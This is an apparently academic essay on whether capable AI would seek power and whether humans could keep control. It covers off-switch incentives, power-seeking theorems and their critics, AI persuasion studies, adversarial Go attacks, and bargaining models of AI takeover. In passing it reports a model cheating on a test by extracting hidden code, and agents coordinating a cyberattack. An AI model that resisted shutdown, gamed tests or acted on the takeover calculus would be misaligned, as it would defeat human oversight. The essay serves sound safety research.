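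Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the coffee robot believes that the person would reach for the switch only if fetching the coffee was about to cause harm, and that this harm would count as −1. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it still expects 0.99, because the interrupted trips are worth 0. If it disables the switch, it completes the harmful trips too, so it expects 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, before subtracting *c*. The robot now does better with a working switch even if *c* is 0. This depends on the robot trusting the person's judgment. If it became sure the person was wrong, it would go back to the original calculation.

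Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can deal with the mismatch between a machine's values and their own. He wasn't sure they can, but he found it reasonable to think they eventually will. He said that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

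This summary is generous because it suggests that the two sides differ mainly in how much risk they will accept, when they also disagreed about how likely the danger is. LeCun said that existential threats can't arise by accident because they have to be designed as such. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. Bengio also worried that even if good safeguards exist, nobody can guarantee that every developer will use them. LeCun's argument depends on most developers being sensible, but one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster.

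### Brakes and seat belts

LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes. Such a car would certainly kill people, he said, and nobody would be stupid enough to build one. He expected some mistakes, as with any new technology, and mentioned that early cars had no seat belts and early jetliners lost their wings. Pinker also trusts people to design precautions as the technology develops.

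In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the AI researcher Alexander Turner agrees that people usually build a technology first and refine it later, but he argues that trial and error can't deal with a mistake that kills everyone. The delay in fitting seat belts led to deaths, he says, but it didn't end the world.

Manufacturers have to fit brakes because a car is useless without them, but a car without seat belts still drives normally. Some AI safeguards resemble brakes, since few customers want an agent that ignores their instructions. A safeguard against an agent resisting replacement is more like a seat belt, because an agent that obeys in ordinary use might sell very well without it. Turner similarly says that a laboratory can release an impressive system without having solved alignment, and that if it holds back, a competitor may release one instead.

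Turner's argument doesn't apply to mistakes that people survive. If machines misbehave in small ways before they can misbehave in large ones, developers can learn from the small failures, as car makers did.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how far the coffee example generalises to other goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

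In a simple example, a machine at a junction can turn left, which switches it off permanently, or turn right into a corridor and settle in one of two rooms, A or B. Each of the three outcomes (off, A and B) gets a different reward of 1, 2 or 3, and the machine is designed only to maximise its long-run average reward, so it heads for the 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards, each a different reward function. Turning right is optimal for the four that give the 3 to a room, even though none of them has anything to do with survival. If the corridor had 99 rooms, switching off would be optimal for only one in a hundred reward assignments.

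To define "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each option the better choice. They prove that, under certain conditions, if one option leads to a copy of everything the alternative leads to, it is better in at least as many versions as the alternative is. If it also leads to something worthwhile beyond that, it is better in more of them.

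The proof pairs up arrangements of rewards. Swapping the rewards of "off" and room A turns any arrangement in which "off" is the best place to end up into one in which A is the best. So each arrangement that favors the left turn has its own partner that favors the right. Arrangements in which room B is the best add to the right's total, because they have no partner on the left.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

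POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward that the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which they subtract because the agent can no longer change it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average runs over many possible reward functions. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

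The result also applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies if a ghost catches it. A player that stays alive can reach thousands of other final states, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues' results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from anyone else. Their results count every shuffled reward function equally, whereas real designers usually try to specify a good one.

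Later theorems relax some of these limits. Clark describes a 2022 result by Turner and Tadepalli that covers a wider class of decision rules. He also describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns some goal that fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that this result comes from analysis, not an experiment.

### From useful to catastrophic

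Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for catastrophe runs together three different claims. Its defenders need all of them:

1. Power would make it easier to achieve many different final goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

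Thorstad, a philosopher, doesn't dispute that power is useful. (His colleague Sharadin is more doubtful. He argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts support dangerous convergence.) Thorstad argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, or the third from the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does hope to be paid every month, which is a mild pursuit of power. But that is far from wanting to rule the world, which he thinks most people would find unappealing.

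His scruples have the same effect as the penalty in the coffee example. A machine could find power extremely useful and still not seek it if it cared enough about the harm involved.

One reply is that the machine's scruples might be faulty. Joe Carlsmith, who has put probabilities on the steps, and other philosophers and AI researchers argue that developers will probably build misaligned systems and that these will seek power. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely. But a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned and threatens nobody. For a catastrophe, the system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs the harm to people. He calls this second failure "rapid swamping". The last row of the table for the coffee example shows it happening when the penalty stays the same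 and the goal becomes ten times as valuable.

Researchers have plenty of examples of training that went wrong. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it was somewhere with lots of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. He tested GPT-4o on Russell's example of an objective gone wrong. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

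That exchange supports less than Thorstad wants it to. Turner already points out in his thesis that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. It is also much easier for a system to say the right thing when a philosopher asks than to do it halfway through a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have explained why it is wrong to extract hidden source code from a test, but METR caught it doing that. Still, cheating on a test is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that none of the examples of bad training comes close to what the third claim requires.

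### Counting to Dreamland

Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that machines would be hostile. Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but an agent might do that to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would, however, make a hostile machine harder to stop.

His cleverest objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contained four states and the corridor still had two rooms, the highest reward would lie in Dreamland in two-thirds of the shuffles. By the theorem's own method of counting, most reward functions would then lead the machine to enter Dreamland. This might work, which would give us an easy way to make such machines safe. More likely, a sophisticated machine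 would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, and that number was the reason for expecting it to avoid "off".

This seems to be a serious problem for using the theorem as a forecast, because the number of states that "off" counts as depends on who draws the diagram. Russell's argument about the coffee robot doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't count states. The robot avoids the switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, and it couldn't fetch coffee in Dreamland either.

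Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting shuffled goals reveals little about which goals a particular agent is likely to have. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the options, most shuffles favour some crime, but he is still no more likely to commit one, because upbringing, like a machine's training, doesn't assign values at random.

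Turner and colleagues concede this too in a footnote, saying that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. So the disagreement is about how reliable training is. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect training to conclude that it should switch itself off rather than disempower humanity. He may be right, but he doesn't prove it, and Turner and colleagues don't prove the opposite.

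### Desires drawn at random

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would want. He calls the machine Sia and draws her desires at random, giving each way the world could turn out a score. Every outcome has the same chance of a high score, high and low scores are equally likely, and one outcome's score gives no information about the others. He then asks what a rational agent with those desires would do.

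If Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, her chances of picking each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. When she makes a series of choices, she also tends to preserve her desires and to favour acts that give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no reason to give better than even odds that she will protect her own life, improve her mind or acquire resources.

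A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival, even though the dead have no choices. Part of Gallow's explanation is that other biases can work against it. One is a bias towards leaving less to chance. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. In an online discussion of a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that these two biases have opposite effects on power-seeking plans, and that he had no idea which was stronger.

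He also distinguishes well between what would be useful and what is worth doing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build up resources would be irrational.

Gallow's result assumes that the scores are independent, but real goals don't produce independent scores. A robot that wants coffee ranks nearly every world in which the coffee arrives above nearly every world in which it doesn't, and the coffee mostly doesn't arrive in worlds where someone switched the robot off early. When scores are related like this, the odds depend on which worlds get similar scores. Random desires are therefore an equally poor model of the machines that people worry about and the machines that developers try to build. The result does show that the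 mere possibility of a machine wanting anything isn't enough to make disaster the default. Gallow concludes that the subject needs more empirical work and less speculation.

### A qualified defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, where each result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything that another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If that option improves the agent's chances whatever its goals, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

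Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because it can normally do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

However, most real options involve trade-offs, and there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option Y lets it pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which is happy with every outcome except one, is certain to be satisfied under X and has an 11 in 12 chance under Y. A fussy agent, which wants only one outcome, has a 1 in 9 chance of getting it under X and a 1 in 4 chance under Y. So nobody can predict which option a machine will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

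Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

The trade-offs matter less if something close to absolute power is available. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about machines that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less about machines in a world like the present one, where pursuing power is dangerous and even the most powerful people can't hope for that much. Greater competence would then put more power within a machine's reach, as well as making it easier to disable a switch.

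Tarsney doesn't claim that such a machine would have to take power from people. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he isn't sure that alignment will be hard. But he says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

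### What is left of the argument

The coffee example holds up best because it doesn't depend on a count of possible goals or on random desires. A machine with an ordinary goal can have a reason to resist a person who might interrupt it, even if it has no wish to dominate, and greater skill can make it worthwhile to act on that reason. The difference between intelligence and motives is therefore not enough to support Provine's conclusion, which also needs a claim about safeguards. LeCun offered such a claim when Russell pressed him.

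The stronger claim, that nearly any goal would lead a capable machine to disempower humanity, is less well supported. The theorem doesn't establish it, and Thorstad's and Gallow's criticisms make it hard to see how any argument that starts from ignorance of a machine's goals could. Even Clark, who thinks a machine with nearly any goal would have a reason to weaken human oversight, concedes that this is only an incentive and doesn't support a prediction until someone can say how strong it is.

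The strength of this argument depends partly on what kind of scruple training produces. If a machine treats disabling its off switch as a drawback to weigh against other things, then a penalty that worked on small jobs may fail on large ones, and growing competence makes the problem worse. If it won't disable the switch under any circumstances, just as Thorstad presumably wouldn't rob a bank for twice the money, then neither larger stakes nor greater skill should change its behaviour. Tarsney allows for this when he says that an agent's aversion to seeking power might override everything else. Both machines would leave the switch alone in a small test, so a tester would have to raise the stakes or make tampering easier to tell them apart.

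## The view that humans would win a contest

Provine also thought that people would win if machines did turn on them, which is a claim about the fourth link. Besides teamwork and traits such as cunning and revenge, he saw some value in irrationality. He writes in his Edge essay that "the irrational is not necessarily maladaptive", because irrational acts can push people out of ruts and lead them to creative solutions. Researchers can check some of these strengths with game theory, and they have tested others by setting machines against skilled people.

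### Unpredictability

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. Ann wins £1 from Bob if they match, and Bob wins £1 from Ann if they differ. Suppose Bob chooses heads with probability *p*. If Ann always plays heads, she gains *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, per round on average. If she always plays tails, she gains 1 − 2*p*. One of these is positive unless *p* is ½, so Ann can win money from Bob on average unless he chooses heads half the time.

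He also has to choose at random. If he switches from his previous choice 60% of the time, he still plays heads in half the rounds, but Ann can bet on a switch and win an average of 20p a round. A machine avoids this with a random number generator, but people find it much harder. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the poker professional Darren Elias, who says that good players try to mix their strategies in a perfectly random and consistent way, but "most people just can't."

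A person could choose by tossing a coin, and the machine couldn't beat them either, but they would only draw. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), give the same result for rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't lose on average. They add that in more complicated two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy with this guarantee also profits from an opponent's mistakes. A machine using such a strategy would beat an erratic player rather than be confused by them.

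This is true of games with fixed rules, but a real conflict has no agreed list of moves. Provine could reply that people are good at improvising.

### Revenge and threats

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a better reason to value irrationality in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works only if the other side believes it, so seeming irrational can help. Suppose a boy is thinking of stealing a £1 apple, and chasing him would cost the greengrocer £5 in lost sales. If she cares only about money, she won't chase him, so he can safely take it. But if he knows that she loses her temper and chases thieves whatever it costs, he leaves the apple alone and she doesn't have to chase him.

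A programmer could also give a machine a rule to retaliate however much it lost by doing so, and unlike an angry person, the machine wouldn't calm down. A burglar alarm already calls the police however little the burglar has taken. Convincing people that the machine would follow its rule would be harder. An angry face is difficult to fake, but nobody can yet confirm from a language model's parameters that it will carry out a threat, and its developer could retrain it at any time.

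In the excerpts that MIRI collected, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks how anyone could punish a machine caught stealing. He says that threatening it with execution would have no meaningful effect unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. But Russell's coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even without such programming, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. So the threat of a shutdown might deter the same machines that have a reason to resist one, provided they expect people to be able to carry out the threat.

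### Bluffing and negotiation

Provine left open whether anyone could program a machine to deceive. In poker, nobody had to program deception explicitly. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. At first it played at random. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more or less it would have won with each alternative decision, and made the better choices more likely next time. Betting heavily on a weak hand sometimes pays, so the program learned to bluff.

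Pluribus trained for eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During a game, it also searched ahead from the current position, which let it respond to bet sizes that weren't in its training, such as $150 when it had trained only with $100 and $200.

Pluribus won two tests described by Carnegie Mellon University, where the two researchers worked. In one, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, Elias and another champion, Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. Pluribus beat the 13 professionals by 48 milli big blinds (thousandths of the larger compulsory bet) per game, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* puts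 this at about $480 per 100 hands, which Brown says is roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. The standard error was 25 milli big blinds, so luck may account for part of the result.

Brown also told Discover that Pluribus wins even when the professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, so in this case the more flexible side lost, which is the opposite of what Provine expected.

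Unlike poker players, the seven players in the board game Diplomacy need one another's help, even as they compete for territory. They negotiate in private and don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the game in ordinary English. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters rejected any that were nonsensical or strategically poor.

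Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. SciTechDaily reports that it played against 82 people, and the researchers saw no message suggesting that any of them thought they were playing with a machine. Suspicion didn't help the human players much, though they had little reason to suspect a machine in 2022.

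Cicero is weak evidence about lying, because its designers tied its messages to the moves it was planning to make, partly to make it as honest as possible. However, it recalculated its plans after every message, so it could still break a promise that had matched its plans when it was made.

Earlier Diplomacy programs that learned only by playing against themselves did badly in games with several people, because their habits didn't match what human allies expected. This gave people an advantage, and Cicero's designers removed much of it by training Cicero on human games.

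### Persuasion

A machine that could persuade its supervisors wouldn't have to defeat them. Dietterich trusted engineers to limit the resources a new system may use, and he thought the idea of a "devious" system persuading people to give it more was great science fiction.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the change against that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political. AI models shifted ratings by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did:

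| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, during which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

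The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive it was. Accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

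The advantages Provine saw in being "emotional beasts of the herd" didn't show up here. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI model increased the average gift by 21.3p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6p.

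Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers. A supervisor with a reason to be wary might be much harder to persuade, and shifting opinion on a policy question by 13 points is very different from getting an engineer to hand over a password. Fading wouldn't matter much in the engineer's case, though, since the engineer has to give way only once. Dietterich's limits could still work, but they depend on people who might be open to persuasion. The results also suggest that making the machine write slowly and briefly would be a fairly easy precaution.

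### The trick that beat superhuman Go programs

Provine's best evidence comes from the board game Go. The top programs are far stronger than any human player, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, in almost every game (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo didn't search ahead, and a simple hand-written rule stopped it completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the corrected program, and the adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones,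 which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of its games to the adversary. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

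The adversary is terrible at Go in general. *Human games*, a web page by the same researchers, records that Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat it in both of their games. Yet the adversary can beat KataGo, which can beat the world's best professionals.

People can use the ring trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice. He learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. Against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, he won six of nine games.

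This is close to what Provine had in mind, since a weaker human player used cunning to baffle a less flexible opponent. But a machine discovered the trick, after playing more than a million games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of its many human opponents had found this weakness. Finding it also required a copy of KataGo that didn't change. In a real conflict, people might well have such a copy, because developers keep the models they train. But the copy would be less useful if the system had kept learning after the copy was made.

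In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary was soon winning a few games at most. But after further training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs and trained new adversaries against each. After Wu's extra practice, which had continued until May 2024, KataGo still lost 56% of games. A version of KataGo trained through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 42%. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the design was to blame, and it lost 78%. All three programs used 65,536 visits per move. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which people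 find no harder to counter than the old one. One adversary found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The repairs did increase the resources an attack needed. Blocking a known attack also took few resources, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

These results show that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs make these mistakes because they practice against copies of themselves. A program whose opponents all play as it does may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. Provine thought irrational acts could get people out of similar ruts.

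Counting on such weaknesses would be a mistake, however, because a machine could search for blind spots in people too, and people are harder to retrain than a Go program. The participants in the persuasion experiments seem to have had such a blind spot, since they responded to the number of claims and mostly didn't notice which ones were false.

### Teamwork

Most human achievements are the work of groups. No single person could build a telephone from raw materials or feed a city. People do these things together by dividing the work, writing down what they learn, and setting up firms and governments that outlast their members. If human power comes mainly from this cooperation, a machine could be more intelligent than any individual and still be much weaker than humanity. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, made a similar point in a 2022 list of counterarguments to the case for expecting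 an AI catastrophe.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig is also sceptical about how much intelligence can do by itself. In an essay that MIRI excerpts, he complains that people treat intelligence as a "monolithic superpower", even though the smartest person isn't always the most successful. He once spent an hour reading and thinking about news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubts that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He adds that some problems need more computing power than anyone will have, however clever they are.

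Norvig's example supports Provine's view less than it seems to. A machine that couldn't bring peace to the Middle East might still be able to make things there much worse, because doing harm requires much less cooperation than getting many people to agree to peace.

In his 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun cited corporations and governments as a precedent for collective control. They are already "super-human" in his sense, and societies have long used laws to shape their behaviour. He admitted that this occasionally fails, and called such failures a more immediate threat to humanity's existence than AI. Russell was less reassured. He said that Facebook's platform operates inside a company designed to maximise profit, which "means we cannot switch it off". Corporations also depend on employees who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, a check that a company run entirely by machines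 would lack.

The main reply to the argument from teamwork is that machines can form teams too. Raising and educating an engineer takes over twenty years, whereas a developer can duplicate a trained model, with all of its skills, by copying files. Omohundro expected most advanced systems to see that copies of themselves would be useful and to make them. Another contributor in 2015, the computer scientist Roger Schank, told readers not to worry about a household robot "chatting up other robot servants and forming a union", because nobody would have a reason to build that ability into a servant. Developers have since built agents that can communicate and work together, and in July 2026 hundreds of them coordinated in an attack on another company's computers. Provine himself asked what kind of command structure a team of machines would need, and whether groups of them would develop their own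 politics and culture.

Copies have weaknesses as a team, though. If the ring trick beats one copy of KataGo, it beats them all, while a group of people with different backgrounds is less likely to share a blind spot. Copies may also have different goals. Two copies of a model trying to make money for different clients are competitors.

Humans wouldn't all work together. Some people would work for a hostile machine because it paid them or because they didn't know what it was. Institutions may also take months to agree on a response to something that happens in an afternoon. Teamwork probably helps people most against a machine that is only somewhat more capable than a single person, or one that needs a long time to prepare.

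### Physical attack and defensive machines

LeCun also thought people would win because no machine, however clever, can escape the laws of physics. It has a certain size and certain needs, so people could attack it physically. Exploiting that vulnerability doesn't take much intelligence, he argued, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.

He is right that intelligence doesn't decide every fight. Today's most capable models depend on large data centres, and people currently provide the electricity, cooling and repairs these need. That dependence also gives people leverage in bargaining. But cutting the power works only if people know where every copy is running and are willing to lose the data centre's other services. The comparison with a virus also supports the opposite conclusion, because viruses kill people and not computers.

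LeCun's other reason was that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He argued that with similar computing power, the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador similarly imagined "protector robots", at least as well armed as other robots, whose only aim would be to stop those robots killing people.

The Go results support LeCun surprisingly well. The ring adversary was a specialist that could do almost nothing except beat KataGo, and researchers trained it with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it practised against a fixed version of KataGo, and a hostile machine could train a specialist too. A defensive machine also has to withstand every attack, which in Go has favoured the attackers so far.

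Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve". Bengio took him to mean that the protector robots might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and could have the wrong values. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems and not over people. That would help if the robots respected the limit, but the argument was about whether machines respect such limits.

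LeCun also suggested that if a machine became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, an equally powerful machine could set them instead. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who helped invent the method, pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the other network can settle on a single kind of output that passes as real. A supervising machine would therefore have to keep learning, and people would need a way to check that it was still learning the right thing.

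## Whether humans and machines with opposed goals would fight or settle

Two sides can want incompatible things and still not fight. Most lawsuits settle before trial, because a trial costs both sides money that they could have divided between them. If a capable machine's goal conflicted with people's, perhaps because it wanted resources that they also needed, it might make the same calculation and offer a deal. The third link would then fail even if the first two held, and who would win a fight would mainly affect the terms of the deal.

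Zador relied on this idea in the 2019 exchange when he said the coffee robot would have to expect retaliation. Political scientists have worked out when such reasoning prevents conflict.

### The price of a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when both sides know that fighting brings losses. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides wanted. If they could agree on a similar division beforehand, they would avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they failed to reach such an agreement, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

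Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 1, which might be electricity, land or computing power. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Suppose also that the AI would win with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and humans can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 and leaves the rest to humans.

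In general, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning, the range runs from *p* minus the AI's cost of war to *p* plus the humans' cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so some deal is possible whenever fighting costs something.

Retaliation increases the AI's losses from a war. If people could raise those losses from 0.1 to 0.3, the AI would settle for as little as 0.3 of the prize. The threat Zador points to therefore makes a deal easier to find and gives people better terms, but only if the AI expects them to carry it out.

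A settlement may still leave the weaker side with little. If the AI had a 0.95 chance of winning, it would demand at least 0.85 of what is at stake, leaving humans at most 0.15.

The model also assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. An off switch seems impossible to divide, because people either can switch the machine off or can't. Fearon thinks that truly indivisible disputes are rare, since the sides can compensate each other in some other way or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. A lottery that gave the AI control of its switch with probability 0.6 would be better than war for both sides. But if humans lost the draw, they would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to them, so they would have a reason to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes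 are really a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war exists but they can't commit themselves to abide by it.

Leaving bargaining out makes the outlook much worse. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that either obeys or seizes control for good, and whose attempts to seize control always succeed. In one version, the AI earns 1 per period, values each period's earnings at 0.99 of the previous period's, and faces a 1% chance per period that people will shut it down. Obeying is worth about 50 to it, and seizing control is worth 99 minus a one-off cost, so it seizes control unless that cost is above about 49. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists unless a takeover would leave the AI worse off.

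But suppose the cost is 20. If people credibly promised to cut the chance of a shutdown to 0.25% per period, obeying would be worth about 80 and seizing control 79, so the AI would obey. Saklakov's model doesn't allow for such a promise. The promise would also be awkward to make, because people would be giving up most of their use of the off switch in exchange for peace.

### Which machines the model covers

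In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He thinks the conditions that usually let humans settle disputes peacefully might be missing between humans and AI, for three reasons: poor information, shifts in power, and a lack of what game theorists call focal points.

His argument covers only AI systems with goals that conflict with people's, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Much stronger ones wouldn't need to bargain because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as a person who steps on an anthill doesn't negotiate with the ants.

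Goldstein thinks that even without a government, scattered AI systems with some ability to coordinate could fight something like a civil war or a guerrilla campaign. The model fits such a conflict less well because it treats each side as a single decision-maker. Humanity isn't a single decision-maker either, since a company might accept terms that a government would reject.

The argument applies only while machines have human-level power. If they pass through that range quickly, this period will be short, though it may be when people have the most influence over what comes next.

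### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and humans put it at 0.4. War would still do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. The AI then demands at least 0.7, and humans will concede at most 0.5, so no split satisfies both.

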